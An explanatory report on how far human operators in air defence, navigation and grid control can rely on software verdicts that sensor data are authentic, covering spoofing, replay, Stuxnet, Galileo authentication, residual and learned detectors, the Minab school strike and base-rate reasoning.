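# When human operators can reasonably rely on AI to verify that sensor data are authentic

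## Sensor data, false data and the meaning of "authentic"

Sensor data are readings from instruments such as radars, cameras, satellite receivers and pressure gauges. In air defence, missile warning, aviation and power grid control, people approve serious actions based on little else. An air-defence officer may have to fire at an aircraft that nobody on the site can see. A grid controller may cut the power to a whole district because of readings from a distant substation. In this report, the operator is the person who must approve or refuse such an action on the basis of sensor data.

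An adversary who can falsify sensor readings can influence the action taken on them without access to the operator. Engineers have therefore written software that checks incoming data for signs of forgery and gives an authenticity verdict, which classifies the data as authentic or not. Operators usually have little chance to check this verdict, because the evidence may lie in tiny irregularities across thousands of radio pulses and the decision may be due in minutes. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), Oliverio reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled military decisions, because the technology leaves people less time to step in.

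It therefore matters a lot when an operator can reasonably rely on the verdict, that is, act on it without confirming it first. The answer depends on what the verdict means, which is less than the word "authentic" suggests.

Suppose an air-defence officer's screen shows the track of an aircraft approaching a defended city. It is 60 kilometres out and flying at 250 metres a second, so it will arrive in four minutes. Nobody on board answers the radio. Next to the track, software has marked the radar data "authentic". The officer can alert the missile crews, which has little downside and is easy to undo, or order them to fire.

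### From the aircraft to the screen

The track on the officer's screen begins with a pulse of radio waves. The radar sends out the pulse, an object in the sky reflects a small part of it, and the antenna picks up the echo. Radio waves travel at a known speed, *c*, of about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay *t* between pulse and echo gives the distance:

distance = *c* × *t* / 2

The division by two accounts for the pulse travelling out and back. For an aircraft 60 kilometres away, the delay is 400 microseconds (millionths of a second). The direction the antenna points gives the bearing.

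The receiver turns the echo into numbers, and a processor throws out returns that look like ground, rain or birds. It records what remains as a single detection, with a distance, a bearing and a time. The radar sends the detection over a network to the command post, where another program joins successive detections into a track and works out speed and heading. The program may merge detections from several radars. It then compares the track with stored records, such as flight plans and the codes that friendly aircraft transmit, and attaches a label like "unknown" or "hostile" before a symbol appears in front of the officer.

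So the officer is looking at a conclusion that software drew from the radar's measurements. The radar measured a delay and a direction, and the software inferred the rest, including that there is one aircraft and that it is the same one as ten seconds ago. Industrial plants have a similar chain: a gauge measures a temperature or a rotation speed, a controller reads the gauge, a network carries the value, a database stores it, and a display in the control room shows it.

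### Where false data can enter

An attacker can start with the physical signal. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as real. Against a radar, a transmitter can record the incoming pulse and send back a copy slightly late. A delay of 100 microseconds makes an object appear 15 kilometres farther away than the transmitter. If the transmitter then shortens the delay by about 1.7 microseconds every second, the object seems to approach at 250 metres a second, like the one on the officer's screen. This happens while the radar is working properly and without anyone touching the network. False GPS signals can mislead an aircraft's navigation receiver in a related attack that airline crews know.

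An intruder who controls the software inside a sensor can make it report any values they choose. Digital signatures do not help much in that case. A signature is a code, computed with a secret key, that shows which device sent a message and that nobody has changed the message since. But a compromised sensor still has its key, so it can put a valid signature on false readings, as *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) points out.

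Data can also be altered between the sensor and the control room. Many power grids and water plants still use communication protocols designed when attacks were less of a concern. Malikussaid and Sutiyo describe two, Modbus (1979) and DNP3 (1993). Neither checks who is sending a message, and both transmit in plain text. Their only protection against changes is basic error checking, which catches noise on the line but not an attacker who alters a value and recomputes the check. The same weakness lets attackers send false commands. In 2000 a former employee with a laptop and a radio transmitter took over the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia and released a million litres of sewage into parks and rivers.

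Attackers can also target stored records. If someone deletes a flight plan or changes an entry in the list of friendly codes, a genuine echo will get the wrong label. This risk grows as armed forces use software to do more of their analysis from large collections of data. Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argues that this kind of analysis makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy, and lists the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting such systems.

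Replay means presenting genuine data recorded earlier as if they were current, and it can happen at almost any of these points. An attacker could send the command post data recorded during last week's raid to provoke a launch. Replaying data from last night's empty sky while real aircraft approach would probably be more useful to the attacker, because an empty screen gives the officer nothing to question.

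### What the word covers

Sensor data are authentic if the stated sensor recorded them from the real scene at the stated time and nobody has altered them since. Data that fail any of these conditions are false data. Software makes a wrong pass when it labels false data "authentic", and a wrong rejection when it labels authentic data "not authentic".

In this definition, "altered" has to mean changed in a way that the system's designers did not intend. Every radar filters and compresses what it receives, so if any change counted, every radar reading would be false.

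"Respond to the real scene" is harder to interpret, because a spoofer's transmitter is also part of the real scene. A workable interpretation is that the thing the sensor is meant to measure must have caused the reading, in the way the sensor's design assumes. For a radar, some object at the indicated place must have reflected the pulse. The delayed copy fails this test because there is nothing at the place where the false aircraft appears. A balloon covered in metal foil passes because it is at the indicated place and did reflect the pulse, even though it is not the bomber that the officer may think it is.

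The retransmitted pulse and the balloon's echo should be kept apart because they call for different evidence, although one can reasonably argue that both are false data, since both fool the officer. A retransmitted pulse may carry traces of the equipment that made it, and software can search the signal for those. The balloon's echo has nothing wrong with it, so the officer needs to identify the object itself, perhaps with a camera or by watching how it moves in the wind.

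False data can also happen to be accurate. If an attacker replays old readings from normal operation while the plant is running normally, the operator correctly believes that all is well but has no good reason to, because the readings would look the same if the plant were on fire.

People often use "authentic" interchangeably with several neighbouring words. Malikussaid and Sutiyo, for instance, put authenticity under the heading of "data integrity", which in their scheme requires data to be both verifiably authentic and tamper-proof. For an operator it is safer to separate the terms:

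| Property | What it concerns | How it differs from authenticity in the officer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Whether anyone has changed the data since a given point | The radar picks up a spoofed echo and delivers it without a single changed digit. The data have integrity but are not authentic. |
| Accuracy | How close the reading is to the true value | A misaligned antenna places a real aircraft three degrees off its true bearing, an error of about 3 kilometres at this distance. |
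| Currency | Whether the data are recent enough for the decision | A genuine detection with a correct time stamp is 90 seconds old. At this speed the aircraft has flown 22 kilometres since. |
| Correct interpretation | Whether the label fits the object | The echo is real, and the "hostile" aircraft is an airliner with a broken radio. |

Integrity is part of authenticity, so data that lack it cannot be authentic. Authentic data can still be inaccurate, old or misunderstood. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, for example, a warning system classified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches, although the light was real and nobody had tampered with anything.

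Currency is the easiest of these to confuse with authenticity, because replayed data are old too. But replayed data have a false time stamp, while data that are merely outdated have a true one, and too much may have changed since then.

### Stuxnet and the recorded readings

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of replay. In Malikussaid and Sutiyo's account, it attacked the Siemens controllers that ran uranium enrichment centrifuges in Iran, using four previously unknown software flaws to spread and gain privileges. It subtly changed the centrifuges' rotation speed, causing extreme mechanical stress that damaged them over time. Meanwhile, it replayed normal operating data to the control room, so the operators' displays showed a stable process.

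Most of the obvious checks would have found nothing wrong with these readings. They described the right plant, and their values were normal because they were recorded during normal operation. A program that checked whether values were within their usual range would not have raised an alarm. Under the definition, though, the data were false for two reasons. The stated time was wrong, and the readings no longer responded to the machines, so a centrifuge could speed up or slow down without changing the numbers on the display.

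Malikussaid and Sutiyo use Stuxnet to illustrate two different weaknesses, a poor digital model of the plant and a data feed that an attacker can falsify. The second seems to describe Stuxnet better. A model that depended on the falsified readings would have shown healthy centrifuges however well it captured their physics. To detect the attack, it would have needed a measurement that the attackers had not replaced.

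The case also shows that false data can be dangerous without raising an alarm. The air-defence example starts with a track on the screen, but an officer whose screen shows no threat and is marked "authentic" relies on the AI's verdict just as much.

### A genuine satellite signal at the wrong time

Satellite navigation makes the definition work harder, because here an attacker can deceive a receiver without forging any content at all. Each GPS satellite broadcasts a message that gives its position and the time of transmission. The receiver notes when the message arrives, and the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. Since the receiver's own clock is slightly off, the measured distance to satellite *i* is

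*d*ᵢ = |*x* − *s*ᵢ| + *c* × *b*

where *x* is the position of the receiver, *s*ᵢ is the position of the satellite, and *b* is the clock error. There are four unknowns, three for the position and one for the clock, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

Now suppose that an attacker puts an antenna at some other place, *y*, and rebroadcasts everything it picks up, loudly enough to drown out the real signals. Engineers call this meaconing. All the signals now reach the victim by way of *y*, with the same extra delay *e*, and the measurements become

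*d*ᵢ = |*y* − *s*ᵢ| + *c* × (*b* + *e*)

This has the same form as before, so the receiver solves it without difficulty and reports that it is at *y*, the location of the attacker's antenna, at a time *e* behind the true time. More elaborate equipment can delay each satellite's signal separately. Every extra microsecond then adds 300 metres to the apparent distance from that satellite, so the attacker can choose where the victim will seem to be. The wrong time can do harm by itself, since power companies use satellite time to compare measurements from substations far apart.

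Whether the data from this signal are authentic depends on whether one means the message or the measurement. The message is authentic because the satellites sent it, nobody has changed it, and a digital signature on it would check out. But the receiver measures the signal's time of arrival, which no longer reflects the receiver's distance from the satellites, so the measurement is not authentic.

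The same ambiguity could easily exist on the officer's screen. "Authentic" might mean that the software looked for signs of spoofing in the echoes, or only that the detections arrived from the right radar with a valid signature. An officer needs to know which of these the software checks to understand the verdict.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southeastern Iranian city of Minab. None of the reporting on the cause points to faked data. The strike is a useful test case because the information behind it could have passed an authenticity check and still been wrong.

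The building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard navy base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, satellite images show that it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and notes an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

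There is also strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike. Just Security cites fragments consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile and a video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base on the same day. The United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a US military inquiry had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible. As summarised in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the inquiry found that officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. President Trump has not accepted this conclusion. He has said he did not think it was the United States, and later that old intelligence or a mistake was "possible".

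It is less certain how the old data survived for so long, because most of the details come from unnamed officials. One told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery did not spread far enough between agencies to reach the people who developed targets (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to a similar warning, dated to 2019, and complains that the military kept revalidating the school as a target anyway. The Pentagon also keeps a list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. A former official told the Associated Press that the list was known to be out of date, and that staff cuts had stopped his office from updating it.

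The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a further claim from CNN's sources in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence. The sources also said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but the findings never reached the database. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets.

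The role of AI is still mostly inferred. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps plan strikes, to identify top-priority targets in Iran. That does not show that Maven selected the school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and unnamed sources blame human analysts. They say the compound had probably been on a target list compiled over decades, while the military's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Just Security says that investigators were reportedly looking at a possible role for AI-assisted tools, though officials thought it unlikely. It also says that if Maven did take in the old label without checking it, the software may have given the error "a false aura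 of analytical confidence".

Albergotti's account seems plausible on the main point, but it appeared less than three weeks after the strike, and much of it describes how such targets are normally handled. It also suggests that reviewers working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target, which is hard to reconcile with later reports of built-in alerts. If those reports are right, some of the software involved gave a correct warning and people overrode it.

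The number of dead is disputed too. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in conflicts, has identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites roughly 175 deaths, around 120 of them children, and Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died. Sources also differ on what the figure of 168 from Iranian state media refers to. The Associated Press reports it as the total, whereas Cohen reports it as the number of children killed, with a further 14 adults. Airwars's count of 157 is probably the most reliable minimum, because those victims have been named.

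An official report could settle some of this. According to Amnesty International USA, a White House spokesperson said on 10 March that the Pentagon would release one in full. Central Command received the findings in April and was still reviewing them in early July. As of mid-October, the report had not been published. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, said that the report had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest.

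The definition applies only loosely to a targeting database entry that labels a building "military", because the label is a judgement drawn from images and other intelligence. But the entry came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and there is no report that anyone tampered with it. The building had once been part of a base. If the alerts worked as CNN's sources describe, the system also did not disguise the age of its information, which distinguishes this case from Stuxnet. On the facts as reported, the entry was authentic but badly out of date, and software that checked only for forgery would have been correct to pass it.

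An authenticity check could not have fulfilled any legal duty the approving officers had to verify the target. They needed to know what the building was in February 2026, and the entry could only show what it had been more than a decade earlier.

The air-defence officer is in a similar position, with four minutes to decide. Suppose the software is right and the radar data are authentic in the full sense. Then a real object reflected the radar's pulses, but the officer still does not know whether the position is accurate, whether the aircraft has turned since the last detection, or whether it is a bomber or an airliner with a broken radio. These things may not matter much for alerting the crews, but an order to fire depends on all of them. If the software had correctly marked the data "not authentic", the officer could not have relaxed either, because an attacker may fake one aircraft to draw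 attention away from a real one.

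## How software checks whether sensor data are authentic

Several very different kinds of software could label data "authentic" on the air-defence officer's screen. A program might check a code attached to the data, compare the readings with what is physically possible, look for traces of a false transmitter in the raw signal, or apply a statistical model trained on examples. Real systems often combine these checks, and an operator who knows which ones are running can tell roughly what kind of false data would still pass.

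| Check | What it measures | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic authentication | Whether a code attached to the data matches a key | The data come from a holder of the key, and nobody has changed them since | A false signal that fooled the sensor before it attached the code |
| Physical consistency | The gap between the readings and a model's prediction | The readings could all be true together | False readings that describe a possible situation |
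| Signal-level checks | Strength, direction and timing of the raw signal, and agreement with motion sensors | The signal has the properties that a genuine one would have | A false signal whose measured properties fall within the normal range |
| Learned detectors | Resemblance to the examples used in training | The data look like the genuine examples | Forgeries unlike those in the training or test data |

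### Cryptographic authentication

A message authentication code, or tag, is a short string of bits computed from a message and a secret key. A receiver with the same key recomputes the tag and compares it with the one that arrived. If anyone has changed the message, the two tags will almost certainly differ.

This is awkward for satellite navigation, where the same broadcast goes to billions of receivers. If they all held the key, anyone who took one apart could forge messages. Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, gets around the problem by releasing each key late. The method's name is Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM*, describe how it works:

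1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a tag, which is a shortened output of a function *F*(*K*, *m*). The message *m* contains the data, the time and the satellite's identity. Nobody outside Galileo knows the key *K* yet.
2. The receiver stores the data and the tag.
3. The satellites broadcast *K*. The receiver confirms that *K* belongs to a chain of keys whose root carries Galileo's digital signature.
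4. The receiver computes the tag for itself. If it matches the stored one, the navigation data are authentic.

After step 3, anyone can compute valid tags, so the receiver has to check that the data arrived before the key became public. To do this, it needs a clock that agrees with Galileo's to within 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the operating mode. It also has to store Galileo's public keys where nobody can replace them.

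OSNMA has been operational since 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph (a device that records driving times) with OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine navigation messages from maliciously modified ones in outdoor tests in Norway.

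However, OSNMA authenticates only the navigation message. Wang and colleagues state that it cannot authenticate the distance measurements, so meaconing can still mislead a receiver. The European GNSS Service Centre says the service does not prevent spoofing, although it makes unauthenticated navigation data easier to identify.

The Signal Authentication Service should close much of this gap by encrypting part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. The receiver downloads locked copies of short pieces of the encrypted signal in advance. When a piece is scheduled to be broadcast, the receiver records what its antenna picks up, and a few seconds later an OSNMA key unlocks the copy. If the copy matches the recording at the expected delay, the receiver treats the measurement as authentic.

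On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to find their positions for the first time. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) says that validation will follow in 2027, before the service becomes operational. In it, Joerg Hahn, ESA's head of Galileo engineering, says that with both services "users will know they can trust the position their device is showing".

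That claim seems a little too strong. A rebroadcast copy of an encrypted signal still contains genuine code, and the same article claims protection only against "a wide range" of spoofing attacks. *Prototyping Galileo Signal Authentication Service* (Fernandez-Hernandez, Winkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype receiver that also has an independent clock, a motion sensor and separate checks for replay, so its designers apparently do not rely on encryption alone. The service also authenticates a position only every 30 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 7.5 kilometres.

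Authentication can also fail on genuine data. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded satellite signals in eastern Estonia during real jamming, which drowns out signals without imitating them. The receiver never lost track of the satellites completely, but authentication failed for some of them even though there was no spoofing. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for more resilient navigation, attributes the problem to strong jamming, whereas the researchers' abstract describes the conditions as moderate. If the abstract is right, such failures could be common near conflict zones.

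A receiver that shows "not authentic" whenever authentication fails would therefore reject authentic data in the places where crews most need it. A separate "could not check" message would be better, because a missing tag and a tag that contradicts the data mean different things.

Ahmed and Zhou (2020) explain in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* that industrial plants often lack cryptographic protection because many sensors and controllers have little memory and processing power and are expected to run for 15 to 20 years.

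Even if every reading had a valid tag, the tags would cover only what happens to the data after the sensor attaches them. A radar deceived by a delayed copy of its pulse would detect a false aircraft and tag that reading like any other.

### Physical consistency

Software can also test whether the readings make physical sense. Ahmed and Zhou use the example of a water tank with a level gauge and flow meters. The level *h* changes at the rate

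d*h*/d*t* = (*Q*in − *Q*out) / *A*

where *Q*in and *Q*out are the flows in and out and *A* is the area of the tank's base. If the area is 2 square metres, and 3 cubic metres flow in each hour while 1 flows out, the water should rise by a metre an hour. A gauge that shows a constant level contradicts the flow meters. The cause could be an attack, but it could also be a broken gauge or a leak.

Larger systems use the same idea with more readings. Let *z* be the list of all measurements and *x* the state of the system, meaning the smallest set of quantities that determines everything else. In the simplest case the two are related by

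*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *H* is a matrix that encodes the physics and *e* is measurement noise. The software finds the state *x̂* that fits the measurements best, predicts what the sensors should have read, and subtracts:

*r* = *z* − *Hx̂*

The difference *r* is the residual. If its size exceeds a threshold, the software flags the data.

Suppose one power line carries current into a junction and two carry it out, and the three meters read 100, 60 and 40 amperes. The state consists of the two outgoing currents, because the incoming current must equal their sum. Here 100 equals 60 plus 40, so the residual is zero.

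Now suppose someone falsifies the first meter so that it reads 130. The best fit (by least squares) is outgoing currents of 70 and 50, which predicts readings of 120, 70 and 50. The residual is (10, −10, −10), and the software raises an alarm if its overall size, about 17 amperes, exceeds the threshold. This test cannot identify the false meter, because all three readings differ from their predictions by the same amount. The software has a better chance of identifying it in a grid with more redundant meters.

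In the same example, the method would miss false readings of 120, 70 and 50. They would leave no residual, because the meters would show those values if the lines carried more current. In general, if false readings equal *Hx′* for some possible state *x′*, the estimate becomes *x′* and the predicted readings match the false ones. Passing the test therefore shows that the readings agree with each other and with the model, but they may not describe the real situation.

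Replayed sensor data obey the physics of the plant because they were recorded from a real process. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 proof by Mo and Sinopoli that, in linear systems, a standard residual test behaves in the long run much as it would with no attack when data are replayed. Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding small random changes to the plant, a technique called watermarking. Old recordings can then be detected because they don't respond to the latest changes as genuine readings would. Watermarking makes detection more likely but makes control of the plant slightly worse.

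*Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on microgrids, which are small networks of local power sources. In the test scenario, an attacker uses electromagnetic interference to shift the voltage and current readings of two sources, and the false readings imitate the circuits' real behaviour. The residual test at each source raised no alarm, as the theory predicts.

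A second check did raise an alarm almost immediately. It used sensors shielded against interference to compare the currents where the sources connect, but it could not show which sources had false readings. The controller therefore switched extra resistance into the circuits two seconds after the attack began. The false readings still matched the circuits without that resistance, so the residuals at the two affected sources quickly rose above their thresholds.

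This active check is promising because the data must reflect a new change, although the extra resistance wastes power. The evidence comes from a laboratory testbed that simulated the electrical network in real time, where Liu and colleagues modified the data to imitate interference with real sensors. They also tried a watermarking method from earlier research, which adds a known pattern to readings before sending them. It missed the attack because the readings were already false when it added the pattern. Like a cryptographic tag, a watermark protects readings only after it is added.

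### Choosing a threshold

Real readings never match a model exactly, because sensors are noisy and the resistance of wires changes as they age or warm up. A residual test therefore has to allow some disagreement. Lowering the threshold for that disagreement lets the software catch smaller falsifications but also makes it reject more genuine data.

Liu and colleagues measured this trade-off for the check at the connection point. They varied how far the real electrical properties typically drifted from the values in the model, and counted how often genuine data exceeded each threshold. They also calculated the largest attack that could stay below each threshold, measured as an error in how the sources share power.

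| Threshold | Wrong rejections with 1% drift | With 3% drift | With 5% drift | Largest error that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 54% | 71% | 2 watts |
| 0.065 | 0.0006% | 4.7% | 23% | 3.5 watts |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.2% | 6.4% | 5 watts |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0.0025% | 9 watts |

At the strictest threshold, an attacker can hide almost nothing, but with 5% drift the software rejects genuine data 71% of the time. The loosest threshold nearly eliminates wrong rejections, but the margin within which false data can pass grows from 2 watts to 9.

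Liu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.065 as a compromise because it keeps false alarms low when drift is mild. However, they also describe 5% as a practical amount of drift from temperature and ageing, and at that level this threshold rejects genuine data nearly a quarter of the time. A plant that kept the factory setting for years could have far more wrong rejections than the original tests suggested, even without an attack or software change.

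Every check that produces a score involves the same choice, including the signal-level checks and learned detectors below. Either error rate is hard to interpret without the other, because a vendor can lower either one by moving the threshold. The best threshold depends on how common false data are and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Signal-level checks

Software can measure a signal's physical properties before a receiver turns the signal into a position or a detection. The simplest property to measure is power, since satellite signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground and a sudden rise in strength suggests a transmitter nearby. In the Estonian study, jamming showed up in the signal-to-noise ratio, in how steadily the receiver tracked each signal, and in small frequency errors. The researchers suggest combining such measures with an analysis of the raw radio recording,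 because any single one is less reliable.

Software can also check the direction that signals come from. Genuine satellites are scattered across the sky, so their signals should arrive from many angles. If measurements from an antenna with several elements show that the signals of eight satellites all come from the same point near the horizon, a single transmitter is probably producing them.

A receiver can also compare the position it calculates from satellite signals with data from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. If the calculated position jumps 15 kilometres in a second while the accelerometers record steady flight, that position is wrong.

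This comparison gets weaker with time because small errors in the accelerometer accumulate. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*. For an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, that is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The software has to allow for this drift, so a check that is strict over seconds becomes loose over longer periods. More expensive inertial sensors drift more slowly.

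Signal-level checks can catch false signals that carry a valid message. They are also well suited to looking for a delayed copy of a radar pulse, if the equipment that made the copy distorted it slightly. But a pass shows only that the measured properties were within their normal range, and a failed check can have innocent causes, such as reflections from buildings or a badly placed antenna.

### Learned detectors and the reactor study

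In a complicated plant, engineers may not be able to write down *H*. They can instead train a neural network on past data to predict what the sensors should show next, and examine the residual as before.

Dahm and colleagues did this with PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. They trained the network only on normal operation, using 33 reactor runs recorded between August 2022 and June 2023. It used eight signals to predict the neutron count (which indicates the reactor's power) 5 seconds ahead. The software averaged the prediction error over the last 5 and the last 60 seconds, and flagged the data if either average was too high.

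To test the software, the researchers replayed recordings of a shutdown while the other data showed the reactor running at high power. An operator who believed the replayed readings would think the reactor was off. The researchers falsified one signal in the simplest version and five in the hardest, including the positions of all three control rods.

The detector was about 93% accurate on the falsified data sets, flagging roughly 81% of the seconds of false data and none of the genuine data. It wrongly flagged less than 1% of the data in separate recordings of normal operation, and did just as well on real emergency shutdowns, which a cruder detector might mistake for an attack.

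The 93% is less informative than the other figures because it depends on the mix of genuine and false data. The published numbers imply that only about a third of the seconds in the attack sets were false, and the genuine seconds were easy to classify. Most of the missed seconds behind the 81% came at the start of an attack, before the replayed power began to fall. Once it began to fall, the detector caught every false shutdown, so it noticed all of these attacks, though some a little late.

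The software wrongly rejected 0.81% of seconds in normal data, or about 29 seconds per hour of operation. Operators could get one long alarm or many short ones, depending on how the errors cluster.

The results also depend on what the attacker could do. Dahm and colleagues assumed an adversary who knew nothing about the detector. Even in the hardest version of the attack, the signals showing whether each control rod was moving remained genuine, so they always contradicted the false shutdown. There, 94% of the flagged seconds broke a simple rule linking the rods' movement to their positions, which helped to distinguish tampering from a fault. When the attack falsified only the neutron count and its rate of change, about a quarter of the flagged seconds broke at least one rule.

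Dahm and colleagues acknowledge that no such detector can find false data that closely match the expected values, but argue that these data would do no harm because they would be so close to the true values that nobody would act differently. This holds only while the expected values are close to the true ones. The detector cannot check this, because it predicts the expected values from other data that may also be false. In the Stuxnet attack, the screen showed the readings an operator would expect while the centrifuges were breaking.

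### AI-made satellite images

No simple equation predicts each pixel in a satellite photograph, so software that looks for fakes usually learns from labelled examples. Image generators tend to leave traces such as repeated textures, roads that end abruptly or unusual patterns in fine detail.

Software can detect fake satellite images with high accuracy in published tests. Yerzhanuly (2025), in *Deepfake Geography*, trained two kinds of neural network on a collection of about 138,000 real and fake satellite images. The vision transformer classified 95.1% of the test images correctly, and the convolutional network 87.0%. The convolutional network sometimes labeled genuine images of deserts and cloudy ocean as fake, apparently because they contain so little structure. This could matter to military analysts, who are often interested in deserts and oceans.

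The test images came from the same two collections as the training images, so the networks had already trained on fakes from the same generators. The collection that supplied most of the images has fakes from only one type of generator and real pictures from only one source. A network can then score well by learning quirks of that generator, or even differences in how the real and fake files were processed, neither of which would help much in detecting a fake from elsewhere.

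To test for this problem, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a benchmark of 8,500 real images and 9,910 fake ones, described in *GDD*. The real images come from six existing collections, and eight recent image generators made the fully synthetic ones. The tests include real images from sources new to the detector, fakes from generators new to it, and both together.

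Arndt and colleagues tested five detectors. Those trained on older, much larger collections, some with a million or more images, did sharply worse on the new benchmark. Those trained on the new images generalized better to other collections. The researchers have an obvious interest in showing that their own data set is the best, but the explanation is plausible: a detector trained on a million fakes from one generator learns a lot about that generator and little about others.

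The benchmark also includes real photographs with local changes, such as an object copied from one image and pasted into another. These are probably closer to what an adversary would want, since someone could hide a few aircraft or add fake ones without generating the whole airfield. Most of the resulting picture would be genuine.

Detectors for ordinary photographs show the same weakness. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) compares several methods across many generators. One older detector scored 100% on images from one generator but about 54% to 56%, close to guessing, on images from latent diffusion models and DALL-E. Its average was 69.6%.

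### When the adversary chooses the attack

A new image generator is simply different from the old ones, and nobody needs to have designed it to fool a detector. An adversary who chooses an attack with the detector in mind is a harder problem, because a benchmark score is an average over whatever attacks the testers included:

average miss rate = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + …

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the test made up of attack *i*, and *m*ᵢ is how often the detector misses it. Suppose 95% of the test is a common attack that the detector misses 1% of the time, and 5% is a rare attack that it misses 60% of the time. The average miss rate is then about 4%, but an adversary who uses only the rare attack succeeds 60% of the time. An adversary could also use an attack that isn't in the test.

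An average like this is meaningful for natural faults, because they are not designed to evade detection. Adversaries may look for attacks that the software misses by studying it, buying a copy, or watching how operators respond to earlier attempts. A detector can also become less useful after its makers publish good results, because adversaries can learn from them which attacks to avoid.

Some researchers try to prove limits on detection errors that hold whatever the attacker does. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, assume an attacker who knows the plant's physics and the detection algorithm, but not the rule that controls the plant. They prove that their method rarely misses an attack above a certain strength. Their limit on how often it rejects authentic data needs a different assumption, that the attacker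 acts intermittently. If the assumptions hold, these guarantees are more useful than a test score, but they don't cover weaker attacks, and a patient attacker might do damage with small changes over a long time.

A new kind of forgery does not weaken cryptographic checks the way it can weaken a learned detector, because designers of cryptographic checks assume that the adversary knows the method and lacks only the key. However, these checks test a narrower claim about the data.

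A learned detector in the officer's software might have caught 98% of spoofed tracks in trials, but that figure measures its performance against the spoofing equipment used in those trials. The rate could be much lower against an enemy who has studied the software, and the officer could not estimate it in four minutes.

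## What a verdict of "authentic" is worth

The makers of a detector can measure what fraction of false data it passes, but the officer needs to know how likely a track is to be false once it has passed. People easily confuse these two numbers, and one can be a thousand times the other.

### From error rates to the chance of falsehood

Suppose the officer's detector passes 99% of genuine tracks and 5% of false ones, and that 1 track in 1,000 is false before any check. That last figure is the base rate. These numbers, like all the others about the officer's decision below, are illustrative and do not describe any real system. A million tracks would then divide up like this:

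| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 989,010 | 9,990 | 999,000 |
| False | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| All | 989,060 | 10,940 | 1,000,000 |

Only 50 of the 989,060 passed tracks are false, or about 1 in 20,000. About 9% of the rejected tracks are false, so a rejected track is still probably genuine.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any numbers. If *p* is the base rate, *m* the share of false data that pass and *g* the share of genuine data that pass, the chance *q* that passed data are false is

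*q* = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*g*)

The numerator counts the wrong passes and the denominator counts all the passes. The rule is often easier to use with odds, meaning the chance that data are false divided by the chance that they are genuine:

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *m* / *g*

A pass multiplies the odds of falsehood by *m*/*g*, which is about 1/20 for this detector, whatever the base rate was.

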